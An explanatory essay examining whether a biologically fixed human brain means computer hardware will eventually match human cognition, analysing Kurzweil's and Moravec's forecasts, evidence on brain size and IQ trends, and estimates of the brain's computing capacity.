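# Does a fixed human brain mean that computer hardware will eventually match human cognition?

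## The argument and its premises

Computers become faster every year, while the human brain stays much the same. Since the 1980s, some engineers and futurists have concluded from this that machines will one day think as well as people do. The best known is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil (2002) put the combined output of all human brains at about 10²⁶ calculations per second and described that figure as "basically, for all practical purposes, fixed". The combined output of the world's computers was millions of times smaller, but it was growing exponentially, multiplying by at least some constant factor in every period. A quantity that grows like this overtakes any fixed quantity if the growth lasts long enough. Kurzweil expected computers to overtake the human total in the 2020s.

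He said machines would dominate "at least from a hardware perspective", but acknowledged that software was progressing much more slowly. To improve software, he proposed reverse engineering the brain. Scientists would work out how it does what it does, and engineers would copy the method.

Kurzweil's wording still invites a stronger reading, because his number is a count of calculations but he says that biological *intelligence* is fixed. In another talk, *The Singularity*, he repeated that "innate biological intelligence is fixed" and gave the same 10²⁶, but moved the crossover to around 2030. This time he left the words about hardware out of the passage, having already discussed software earlier in the talk. Anyone who takes "intelligence" in its usual sense will understand him to mean that machines will become cleverer than people on that date. The number supports only the claim that machines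 will perform more operations than brains do, on one way of counting a brain's operations.

The 2002 figure is also a total for the human species, so a trillion weak machines could together exceed it even if none came near a single brain. Comparing one machine with one person requires a figure for a single brain. Kurzweil gave one in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), where he put each brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and multiplied by ten billion brains to get the total.

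### Capacity, software and training

Computing capacity is the number of elementary operations a system can perform per second, given enough memory and bandwidth (the rate at which data can move between its parts). Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out that a processor will sit idle, however fast it is, if it cannot store the information it needs or fetch it in time. We therefore cannot tell from capacity alone whether a particular computer can do a job.

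Computer speed is usually measured today in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the computer stores as significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. FLOP without the "/s" is a total number of operations, just as miles are a total distance and not a speed.

Older writers measured computing speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one basic step of a processor, such as adding two numbers or moving a number in memory. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) wrote that 1 MIPS is enough for a program to follow a white line in live video, and 100 MIPS is enough for it to follow a road. He estimated the whole brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions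 per second. An instruction and a FLOP are different amounts of work, so the two units convert only roughly.

Hardware is the physical machine. Software directs the machine's capacity to some use, and Carlsmith uses the word for trained models as well as for programs that people write line by line. A trained model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers. A training procedure sets those numbers by trying the model on many examples and adjusting them until the results are good. Running the model means using the finished numbers to produce an answer.

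Training a model takes far more computation than running it. In Carlsmith's example, the image classifier ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. On a computer that performs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, labelling a picture would take one second and training the model more than thirty years. Moravec foresaw something like this in 1998, when he imagined big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own processor, that would do the learning once and copy the result into every robot.

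The word "match" can refer to two different events. *Hardware parity* is the point at which a computer's capacity equals the estimated capacity of one human brain. *Cognitive parity* is the point at which a machine performs cognitive tasks as well as a human does. Carlsmith treats a task as a specified relationship between inputs and outputs. In one of his examples, someone reads an English description of a complex software problem and within an hour produces code that solves it. In another, someone reads a paper submitted to *Nature* and within a week produces a review as good as an average referee's. This definition doesn't involve consciousness, so a machine could reach cognitive parity without settling whether it is conscious. Kurzweil himself thinks that no scientific test could settle that question.

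### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. *Fixed-target premise.* The human brain's capacity is finite and will not change appreciably over the period in question.
2. *Crossing premise.* The capacity of available hardware will exceed that of the human brain.
3. Therefore hardware parity will come. (From 1 and 2.)
4. *Realisability premise.* Some program, run on hardware of at least that capacity, would match human cognition.
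5. *Discovery premise.* Given the hardware, and given that such a program exists, someone will in fact find the program and run it.
6. Therefore cognitive parity will come. (From 3, 4 and 5.)

The argument depends on the premise of a fixed target because any estimate of the brain's capacity describes the brain as it is now. If brains were gaining capacity at anything like the rate of computers, hardware could pass today's estimate and still have less capacity than the brain.

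A shorter version of the argument infers cognitive parity directly from the fixed-target and crossing premises. It says that the brain does not change and computer hardware will surpass it, so computers will think as well as we do. This is invalid because the premises could all be true and the conclusion false. A computer could have a hundred times the capacity of a brain and run only weather simulations, while no machine thought like a person. Kurzweil uses the phrase "an extremely fast calculator" in *The Singularity* to describe hardware without the right software.

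An invalid argument can still have a true conclusion, but this one is missing two premises. The first, realisability, is that at least one of the programs a brain-scale computer could run would match human cognition. The second, discovery, is that such a program will eventually be found. The first could be true without the second because there are so many possible programs. There are 2 to the power of eight million that fit into a single megabyte, a number more than two million digits long, and knowing that one of them would work is no help in finding it.

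Realisability also has a weaker and a stronger form. Carlsmith's report grants the weak form, that "sufficiently powerful computers can perform any cognitive task that the human brain can", which leaves open how much power is sufficient. The premise in step 4 is the stronger claim that the brain's own capacity is enough. If only the weak form is true, hardware parity is not enough and the program needs a larger machine. This only delays the outcome if capacity goes on growing well past the brain's, but it could defeat the argument if growth stops not far above that level.

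The discovery premise also requires somebody to run the program. Moravec estimated that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power, and that their successors a decade later would be more than powerful enough. He still did not expect anyone to use them to imitate a human being, because the owner of a rare twenty-million-dollar machine would have little reason to do so when millions of human beings were available for less. His milestone was therefore brain-scale hardware that cost about $1,000. "Available hardware" in the crossing premise has to mean hardware that people who want to build a thinking machine can get. If the way to find the program is to train it, those people need much more capacity than they would need to run it.

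Hardly any serious author has defended the short version as it stands. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge came close. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that progress in hardware had followed "an amazingly steady curve", and based on that trend he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. But he acknowledged that the realisability premise was disputed, noting the controversy over whether people can create human equivalence in a machine at all. One of his routes, an interface so close that the human user counts as superhumanly intelligent, also does not need a machine that can match a person on its own.

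Kurzweil wrote in the 2001 essay that reaching the brain's capacity "will not automatically produce human levels of capability". He called the hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and said that the organisation and content of the resources matter as well. (In this report, *organisation* means a system's algorithms, the structure of its connections and what it has learned.) Both he and Moravec also argued for the other two premises, realisability and discovery. Moravec argues for realisability on the grounds that computers are universal machines, able in principle to take on any task, and for discovery on the grounds that AI programs have improved whenever researchers got faster computers. Kurzweil rests both premises mainly on the brain, a working example that scientists can scan and engineers can copy. Carlsmith regards the need for software as the basic objection to forecasts from hardware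 alone, but acknowledges that both men anticipated it. Pointing out that hardware is not enough therefore doesn't refute either of them, and a critic has to address their arguments for realisability and discovery.

### Eventually, by a date, and because of hardware

People who discuss this argument often fail to separate three claims: that computers will eventually match human cognition, that they will do so by a certain date, and that faster hardware will make it happen. Moravec's paper makes all three, but some could be true even if others are false.

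He illustrates the eventual claim with a flood. Human skills form a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computer performance is the water, which eventually covers everything. This claim needs all four premises, but each in its weakest form. The size of the brain's capacity hardly matters so long as it is finite, and the discovery may take one century or five, but the effort must never stop for good. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, remarks that studies of physical feasibility tell us at best what will happen "given that people want it to happen", and the point applies to software as much as to chips. Because the claim sets no deadline, no failure to date counts against it.

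A dated claim needs the same four premises, plus a figure for the brain's capacity, a growth rate for hardware, and a year by which someone will have the program. Cognitive parity then arrives on the later of the hardware date and the software date. Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both noticed that, as long as hardware capacity keeps doubling, even a large error in the brain estimate changes the hardware date only slightly. If capacity doubles every twelve months, an estimate that is ten times too low moves the date by a little over three years. If it doubles every eighteen months, the same error moves the date by about five years.

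The argument has no such margin for error on software. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom predicts that computing power will almost certainly reach human level well before 2050, but he concedes that the time needed to solve the software problem is harder to analyse rigorously. He adds that this uncertainty counts against confident sceptics as well as confident believers. The same weakness appears in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts' step-by-step reconstruction of Kurzweil's 2005 book. Kurzweil argues that the software will be ready because the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases double every year. But he never compares that pace with the pace of hardware or uses it to estimate how many years of work remain, so it is unclear whether the software would come in time. Yearly doublings don't show how close we are to understanding the brain if nobody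 knows how much data that requires.

Moravec and Kurzweil both expect sufficient hardware to arrive before machines match human cognition. Moravec's abstract places the required hardware in cheap machines in the 2020s, but he expects machines to match the hardest human abilities only "within another half century", or by the late 2040s, counting from 1998. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book, Kurzweil (2005) gives separate dates for hardware, software and passing the Turing test, in which a machine must converse so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person. He expects the software several years after the hardware. The date of cognitive parity therefore depends on the software forecast, which has weaker evidence behind it.

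The claim that hardware *brings* cognitive parity is different because it is causal. It needs a link between the crossing and discovery premises, so that more capacity makes someone more likely to find the program, or to find it sooner. Moravec asserts such a link in the first sentence of his abstract, where he writes that the performance of AI machines "tends to improve at the same pace" as researchers' access to faster hardware. If he is right, the discovery premise no longer needs a separate defence, and the short version of the argument is nearly repaired. The obvious mechanism is training, which Carlsmith describes as turning computation, data and other resources into software that people would not otherwise know how to make.

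Someone can accept the eventual claim and reject this one. Suppose that brain-scale computers sit in every office for sixty years before a theorist works out how to make them think. All four premises would be true and cognitive parity would have arrived, but the growth of hardware would have had little to do with the timing. Or suppose that a clever enough program reaches cognitive parity on a machine with a tenth of the brain's capacity. Then hardware parity was never the threshold that forecasters should have watched for.

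## In what sense the human brain is a fixed target

The brain's capacity is finite because its size and energy supply are limited. But a fixed target must also stay the same, and whether it does depends on what the target is. The claim that people aren't getting any cleverer may refer to the brain itself, to how people score on reasoning tests, or to what they can do with the help of computers and colleagues. Even if none of these changed, the people judging a machine could change their minds about what counts as matching a human.

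### The brain's biology

Human brains have grown a great deal over evolutionary time, but very slowly by the standards of engineering. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello, Claxton and colleagues (2021) compiled the braincase volumes of 985 skulls from the past ten million years. They used change-point analysis, which fits connected straight lines to the data, to estimate when the slope changed. The fastest growth began about 2.1 million years ago, and at that rate a brain would take about 860,000 years to double in volume.

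DeSilva and colleagues also estimated a change point only 3,000 years ago, give or take a thousand, after which brains shrank. At the estimated rate, they would have lost about 11 percent of their size since then, shrinking some fifty times faster than they had grown before. The researchers thought this was too recent for the usual explanations, such as smaller bodies or the switch to farming. They suggested instead that people in large societies could rely on knowledge stored outside their own heads and on group decisions, so a large brain was no longer worth the energy it used. They compared these societies to ant colonies, which also make decisions collectively.

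Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, disputed the finding using the same data. More than half of the skulls (578) were dated to the last hundred years, while only 23 were from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, when the shrinkage was supposed to have started. Those 23 came from places as far apart as England, Mali and China, which developed complex societies at different times. Villmoare and Grabowski then reran the analysis with only modern humans, replacing the individual skulls with an average for each century. They found no change point over the last 300,000 years or the last 30,000, and concluded that human brain size had been "remarkably stable".

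DeSilva, Fannin, Cheney and colleagues (2023) conceded in their reply, *Human brains have shrunk*, that the glut of recent skulls might have made the shrinkage look more recent than it was. But they maintained that brains had shrunk, citing 19 studies from the past ninety years that report an average fall of 8.5 percent. They also objected to averaging by century, because one unusual skull from a century with few samples then counts as much as hundreds from a century with many. In their revised data, 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls from before the end of the last Ice Age average 1,458 cubic centimetres, and brains today are 100 to 150 cubic centimetres smaller.

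The reply's evidence that brains shrank is stronger than its evidence that they did so 3,000 years ago. It finds a large difference between skulls from before and after that date, but the older group includes Ice Age skulls, so the test could have given the same result if the shrinkage had happened 8,000 years ago. Villmoare and Grabowski's result is also weak evidence that brain size stayed the same, because a sparse series of averages can easily miss a fall of this size.

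Skull volume is a poor guide to computing capacity because it doesn't measure how many connections a brain has or how fast they work. Albert Einstein's brain was slightly smaller than the present world average of about 1,330 cubic centimetres, based on the 2023 reply's conversion from its weight. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* points out that culture and technology advanced during the same ten thousand years in which brains lost about a tenth of their volume. *Shrunken Social Brains?* leaves open whether people in close-knit societies came to need less complex brain activity or whether smaller brains were "doing more with less". If capacity did fall along with volume, computer hardware has slightly less to match.

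Evolution probably won't enlarge the brain soon enough to matter. In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, Gingerich (2022) drew on fourteen studies of fossil braincases and estimated that brain size typically changes by 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individuals vary around the average) from one generation to the next. For people today, that is about 22 cubic centimetres, or 1.6 percent of the average brain. Even if every generation's change were an increase of that size, brains would take about a thousand years to double. In the fossil record, increases and decreases mostly cancelled out, and Gingerich finds phases of more than half a million years with no consistent trend.

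Deliberate selection might be faster. By 2025 a few companies were offering to rank IVF embryos by genetic scores that they claimed could predict intelligence. Even on the very generous assumption that the method worked well and every parent used it from now on, the first children would not reach adulthood until the mid-2040s. If hardware capacity doubled every eighteen months, it would be about four thousand times greater by then.

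### Scores on intelligence tests

IQ scores have changed much faster than the brain's anatomy. Psychologists call their rise over the twentieth century the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, the political scientist who documented it in the 1980s. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* pools 271 samples totaling almost four million people in 31 countries tested between 1909 and 2013. It estimates that overall IQ rose by an average of 0.28 points a year. The estimated gain was 0.41 points a year on tests of fluid reasoning, which ask people to solve unfamiliar problems, and 0.21 on tests of acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary.

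A gain of 0.28 points a year adds up to about 29 points over the period, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Taken literally, this means that the average person of 1909 would score about 71 by the norms of 2013, close to the level at which clinicians consider diagnosing intellectual disability. That is hard to believe of a generation that ran railways and fought a world war, so the scores must partly reflect something other than general ability.

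The gains have slowed in recent decades, and in some countries scores have started to fall. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, cites a review that found reversals in seven European countries. However, *To g or Not to g?* notes that some researchers think a slowdown is plausible but a reversal is unlikely, and that the apparent declines may result from the methods used.

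Norway has unusually good data because its armed forces have tested nearly all young men. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) covers men born between 1962 and 1991. According to Reason's *People Are Getting Dumber*, a press report on the paper, the average score rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989.

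Bratsberg and Rogeberg compared brothers to find out whether genes were responsible. If less able parents were having more children, average scores would fall across the population, but this would not make younger brothers score lower than older ones. *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg, 2019) explains that later children do not inherit better genes than their older siblings when scores are rising, or worse ones when scores are falling. Yet between brothers, scores still rose by 0.20 points a year before 1975 and fell by 0.33 points a year afterwards, almost identical to the figures across families.

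The close match depends on statistical corrections. A simpler method found a much smaller decline within families than between them. The two declines matched only after the researchers adjusted for changes in how parents treat first and later children, the tendency of high scorers' brothers to score nearer the average, and a growing number of missing scores among men whose brothers had done badly. But even the simpler method found a rise and a fall within families, which genetic change in the population can't explain.

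It is less clear that the men's general ability rose and fell. In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) analysed the three parts of the Norwegian test, which has not changed since 1954. They found that the rise came mainly from puzzles that involve completing a pattern of figures, while the later fall came from word comprehension and numerical reasoning. They attribute the rise and the fall to specific skills and to changes in how the test works for different generations. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a meta-analysis of more than 3,000 score changes, also finds that trends differ by ability, from a loss of 0.11 points a year to a gain of 0.30.

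These studies don't contradict the premise that the brain's capacity is fixed, because their results don't require its hardware to have changed. They show that people with much the same genes can perform differently within a single generation, depending on how they grow up and what they practise. A forecaster who defines the target as human test performance therefore has to accept that the target can shift somewhat, and to specify which abilities and which year's population the machine must match.

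### People with tools

Part of the decline in Norway may come from computers. The review *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* cites researchers who attribute the fall in arithmetic and vocabulary scores to social and technological change, including reliance on digital tools for calculation. A conscript who struggles with long division on paper can still get the right answer from his phone, probably faster than his grandfather could have worked it out. Whether he has become worse at arithmetic depends on whether using the phone counts as part of his ability.

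The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that objects outside the head should sometimes count as part of a person's mind. In their best-known example, Inga recalls the address of a museum, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers say that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as biological memory does for Inga. If we would call a process cognitive when it happened inside the head, they argue, we should call it cognitive when it happens outside. They don't extend this to every reference book. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, consults it easily and trusts what he finds there without checking.

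Critics reply that a tool can be closely connected to a mind without being part of it, just as running shoes help a runner without being part of her legs. But if Clark and Chalmers are right, actual human minds are not a fixed target. A smartphone user's cognitive system would include a processor, and that part would improve whenever hardware does.

A defender of the premise can consistently say that it concerns the brain alone, but this makes the target less interesting. Few people do serious intellectual work with only their brains, and a mathematician without paper, books or colleagues is much less capable than the one a machine would have to match in practice.

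People who work with AI are a harder case, because the machine is then on both sides of the comparison. If a person using an AI system passes on its answers except when she knows better, the two together will do at least as well as the system alone. In practice, people sometimes overrule good advice and make the result worse. When the system alone does as well as a person using it, the person adds nothing, and this may happen long after the system has overtaken people who work without it.

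A person working with a machine always has more capacity than the machine alone, but if the brain's capacity is fixed and the machine's keeps growing, the difference soon becomes negligible. Call the brain's capacity *B* and the machine's capacity *C*. Together they have *B* + *C*, so the machine's share is *C* / (*B* + *C*). That share is half when the two capacities are equal and 99 percent when *C* is 99 times *B*. Kurzweil suggested in 2002 that perhaps only one part in a trillion of all intelligence would eventually be biological.

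The same reasoning applies to brain implants. Today's implants treat medical conditions, for instance by letting a paralysed person move a cursor, and none has made healthy people better at reasoning. A future implant that did so by adding processors would raise the person's capacity, but the extra capacity would come from computer hardware, so it would count as a gain for humans only in the sense that a smartphone does.

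### Whose performance counts

"Human-level" could mean the level of a typical person or of the best one. The choice has little effect on hardware parity if brain size is any guide, since the standard deviation in brain volume is only about 11 percent of the average. It has a large effect on cognitive parity. Carlsmith's example of a machine that reviews a *Nature* paper as well as an average referee sets a standard far above the typical person, because those referees are trained scientists and most people could not write such a review in a year. No individual has ever met the stricter standard of equaling the best person in every field.

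The target also depends on whether a forecaster means one human brain or all of them combined. Kurzweil's total for the whole species is ten billion times his figure for one brain, or about 33 doublings. At the same growth rate, switching from one figure to the other therefore moves the date of hardware parity by decades. The collective figure is also less fixed than the individual one, because the population grows. It was a little over six billion when Kurzweil gave his talk in 2002 and is more than eight billion now.

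Adding up brains also leaves out how people work together. Ten billion people who never spoke to one another would have the same total capacity as ten billion who ran universities and markets, but they would achieve far less. The individual standard is suitable for judging whether a machine could do someone's job, but judging whether machines could replace human science requires the collective one. Kurzweil, like Moravec, expects engineers to copy what one machine has learned into others, so a machine that met the individual standard could soon be followed by many more, though each would need hardware to run on.

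People sometimes change the standard after a machine has met it. Chess was once a favourite test of machine intelligence, but when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, many people concluded that chess did not require intelligence after all. Changing the standard can be a reasonable response to evidence. Deep Blue won by searching enormous numbers of positions and could only play chess, so its victory showed that skill at chess was a worse sign of general ability than people had assumed. Changing the standard can also be an excuse, and a person who does it every time will never have to admit that a machine has matched us. We can distinguish the two by asking people to specify the test in advance, including the tools that the human competitors may use, and holding everyone to it afterwards.

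The biomedical engineer Gerald Loeb (2015) thinks the standard keeps moving as scientists learn more about the brain. In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, he compares AI to space travel. Rockets improved quickly, but astronomers were meanwhile discovering that the universe was far larger than anyone had thought, so its known edge receded faster than the rockets advanced. Similarly, he says, chips may soon have as many transistors as the brain has neurons, but neuroscientists have learned that a single neuron does far more than a transistor, and they will keep finding details that matter.

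Loeb describes changes in our knowledge of the brain, not in the brain itself. His objection is therefore a reason to doubt any particular estimate, but it doesn't undermine the premise that the brain is a fixed target. To rule out hardware parity, he would need the estimates to keep rising as fast as hardware improves, forever. That is difficult to believe of an object that weighs about 1.3 kilograms, and some of the details neuroscientists discover may not matter for cognition. Loeb himself allows that the process may eventually end with something like human intelligence.

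### How the changes compare with hardware growth

The table compares several of these changes by how long hardware would take to make up for them, assuming that capacity doubles every eighteen months. In 2002, Kurzweil claimed a faster pace, with the computing power available for a given price doubling in less than a year. Every figure in the last column would double if the doubling time were three years, which is the figure he gives for the start of the twentieth century.

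| Change in the target | Size of the change | Hardware growth that offsets it |
|---|---|---|
| Brains grow by Gingerich's typical step, always upwards | 1.6 percent per generation | About two weeks per generation |
| Brains lose capacity in line with the volume loss in DeSilva and colleagues' 2021 estimate | 11 percent less in 3,000 years | None; machines gain about three months |
| World population grows, on the collective standard | About a third since 2002 | About seven months |
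| Neuroscientists raise their estimate of the brain's capacity a thousandfold | 1,000 times | 15 years |
| A forecaster switches from one brain to all of humanity | 10 billion times | 50 years |

The table has no row for the Flynn effect because IQ scores rank people against one another and do not convert into operations per second. Even if the whole twentieth-century gain in IQ scores amounted to a doubling of every brain's capacity, hardware would make up the difference in eighteen months.

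Biological change is therefore far too slow to keep the brain ahead of hardware, provided that hardware keeps growing at roughly this rate. If growth stopped just short of the brain's capacity, even small biological changes could matter. The larger entries in the table come from forecasters' errors or choices, and they delay hardware parity but do not prevent it. Only two kinds of drift could keep pace with machines indefinitely. One is improvement in people's tools, which matches the growth of hardware because the tools are hardware, although the brain's share of the combined capacity keeps shrinking. The other is a change in the definition of intelligence, which a judge can revise each time machines meet it, however much capacity the machines have.

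## How much computing a human brain is worth

Manufacturers publish the speed of their chips, but forecasters have to estimate the speed of a brain. Neuroscientists can count the brain's cells and measure the energy it uses, but to get a number of operations per second, a forecaster has to match something that happens in the brain with something a computer does. Published estimates run from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ operations per second, mainly because people have matched different things.

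### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec started with the retina, the thin sheet of tissue at the back of the eye, whose job engineers had partly learned to imitate. It has about 100 million neurons, but only a million of them, the ganglion cells, send fibres through the optic nerve to the rest of the brain. Each ganglion cell covers a small patch of the image and signals an edge when brightness differs across the patch, or movement when brightness changes over time. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina seemed to process about ten images a second. A million detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second comes to 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

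Moravec then treated the 1,500-cubic-centimetre brain as about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, for the whole brain.

Both parts of this calculation are rough. Carlsmith lists several things the retina does besides detecting edges and movement, such as anticipating where a moving object will be and signalling when an expected flash does not occur. The size ratio is also uncertain. Moravec described a retina less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. Carlsmith cites the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who gives it an area of 25 square centimetres and a volume of 0.4 cubic centimetres. On those figures, the brain is only about 4,000 times as large as the retina, and the same method yields 4 × 10¹² instructions per second.

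Moravec checked his estimate against chess. He equated the speed at which Deep Blue's specialised chips processed moves with a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, about 1/30 of his figure for the brain. Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov, which implied that Kasparov used his brain for chess with about 1/30 efficiency. Moravec found this plausible because chess is a strange problem for a brain, and he took it as support for his estimate.

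The check is weaker than it looks because he had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. He got 1/30 by dividing Deep Blue's speed by the estimate he was checking. If he had put the brain at 10 billion MIPS, the efficiency would have been about 1/3,000, which sounds just as reasonable for an organ that did not evolve to play chess. At most, the comparison makes figures far below 3 million MIPS look unlikely. Even that assumes Kasparov, who examined far fewer positions than Deep Blue, needed as much computation to play as well.

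### Volume or neurons?

Other researchers soon questioned the estimate. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) complained that Moravec had not tried to anticipate objections. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, raised several in the same exchange. He called the estimates "fairly robust" overall but warned that MIPS ratings depend heavily on the benchmark and the type of processor. He also thought the retina was a poor sample of the brain, because it is flat, repetitive and highly optimised. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more.

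Sandberg also rejected the comparison by volume and preferred to count neurons. He put the brain's total at 10¹¹ to 10¹², which is 1,000 to 10,000 times the retina's 10⁸, and concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too small. But his ratio implies that the figure is ten to a hundred times too large, because multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 1 million to 10 million MIPS, compared with Moravec's 100 million.

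A separate estimate by Sandberg was a hundred times higher than Moravec's. He divided the cortex into about 10⁸ columns of around 100 neurons each and treated each column as a single unit. If each column connects to 1 percent of the others, there are about 10¹⁴ links between columns. At 100 signals per second on each link and one instruction per signal, the total is 10¹⁶ instructions per second, or 10 billion MIPS.

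Moravec replied that volume is a much better guide than neuron count. Evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, using the same amount of material and energy, so he expected it to get as much useful computation as possible from each unit of volume. He granted that the retina might be unusually efficient, because vision matters so much and the tissue has to be thin enough to be transparent, which would make his figure for the brain too high. But the rest of the brain may have evolved better solutions because it doesn't have to be transparent, which would make the figure too low. He also distrusted estimates that count signals between cells, like the one from columns, because "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it".

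The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, partly supports Moravec on neuron counts. It holds about 80 percent of the brain's neurons but accounts for only about a tenth of its mass and less than a tenth of its energy use. Most of these neurons are tiny and have few connections. A forecaster who scales by neuron count therefore bases most of the estimate on the cerebellum. Yet a few people are born without one, and some of them reportedly show only mild effects on their intelligence.

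Carlsmith applied several scaling rules to Moravec's retina estimate and to newer models of the retina. The newer models are artificial neural networks, which are trained and consist of layers of simple units that add up their inputs and pass on a result. They predict the electrical pulses that an animal's ganglion cells produce in response to natural scenes, rather than detecting edges. One network, trained on salamander cells, needs about 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell, and another, trained on primate cells, needs about 10⁸. Moravec had allowed only 1,000 instructions per second per cell.

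| Scaling rule | Brain compared with retina | From Moravec's 10⁹ instructions per second | From the newer networks' 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ |
| Energy use | 4,000 times | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Volume or mass | 4,000 to 100,000 times | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ |
| Synapses (connections) | 100,000 to 1 million times | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ |

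The choice between neurons and volume, which Sandberg and Moravec argued about, changes the answer by a factor of 100 at most, while replacing edge detection with exact pulse prediction changes it by a factor of 10,000 or more. But the larger estimates may reflect the networks more than the retina. The salamander network takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict a single cell, and predicting more cells at once adds little to the total, so the computation per cell depends mostly on how many cells share the network. Carlsmith assumed 2,500 cells. If he had assumed the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment, the computation per cell would have been about two hundred times higher.

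The newer retina figures also look high compared with EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier. It sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do and uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten images a second. That is half of what the salamander network uses to process a tiny black-and-white patch, although recognising a dog seems harder than anything the retina does.

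An estimate can also start from a classifier like this instead of the retina. The classifier's internal units respond to some of the same features as cells in the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. If classifying images took up 1 percent of the brain, the whole brain would be worth 10¹² FLOP/s, and if it took up 0.01 percent, the figure would be 10¹⁴. But nobody knows the right fraction. The visual cortex does much more than classify images. In recordings from 307 cells in the first stage of the visual cortex in monkeys, what the animal was looking at explained more than 15 percent of the variation in activity for only about half of the cells. Carlsmith takes such estimates as weak evidence that his main range, which he reached by another method, is not much too low.

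### Counting signals between neurons

Most estimates are based on the number of signals that pass between neurons, rather than on what a brain region does. A neuron fires by sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a fibre that branches to thousands of other cells. At each junction, or synapse, the arriving spike can release chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Neuroscientists often summarise the size of this effect as a single number, the synapse's weight.

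Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method because it estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to perform its tasks. His functional method instead scales up from the retina or the visual cortex. The core of the mechanistic calculation has two steps.

- 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses each second.
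- 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per arrival = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Energy limits the average firing rate, even though some neurons can fire more than a hundred times a second. According to one study that Carlsmith relies on, an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron in the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 per second would take more than the whole body uses. Earlier writers assumed much higher rates. Kurzweil multiplied 10¹⁴ connections by 200 calculations per second each to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Bostrom, in 1998, assumed 100 signals per second at each synapse and got 10¹⁷ operations per second. With Carlsmith's firing rate and one calculation per spike, Kurzweil's 10¹⁴ connections would need only 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ calculations per second.

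The low end of one FLOP per spike assumes that a spike only adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one addition. The high end of 100 more than covers the 40 FLOP that Sarpeshkar allows for the way the spike's effect builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds. The estimate must also include learning, because synapses change with experience. Several of the experts Carlsmith interviewed were comfortable with 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for learning too, based partly on the methods engineers use to train artificial networks, where the learning step takes about as much computation as running the network.

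This calculation leaves out some of the brain's signalling mechanisms. Carlsmith considered six of them, including glia, which are non-neuronal cells, and hormone-like molecules that drift between cells. He thought none would add much to the total, usually because they are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes. A neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release one packet of the drifting molecules, and an average non-neuronal cell uses only about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron. He was less sure about direct electrical connections between neurons. If a computer had to update them every millisecond, they could account for most of the computing needed, even if they were hundreds of times rarer than chemical synapses.

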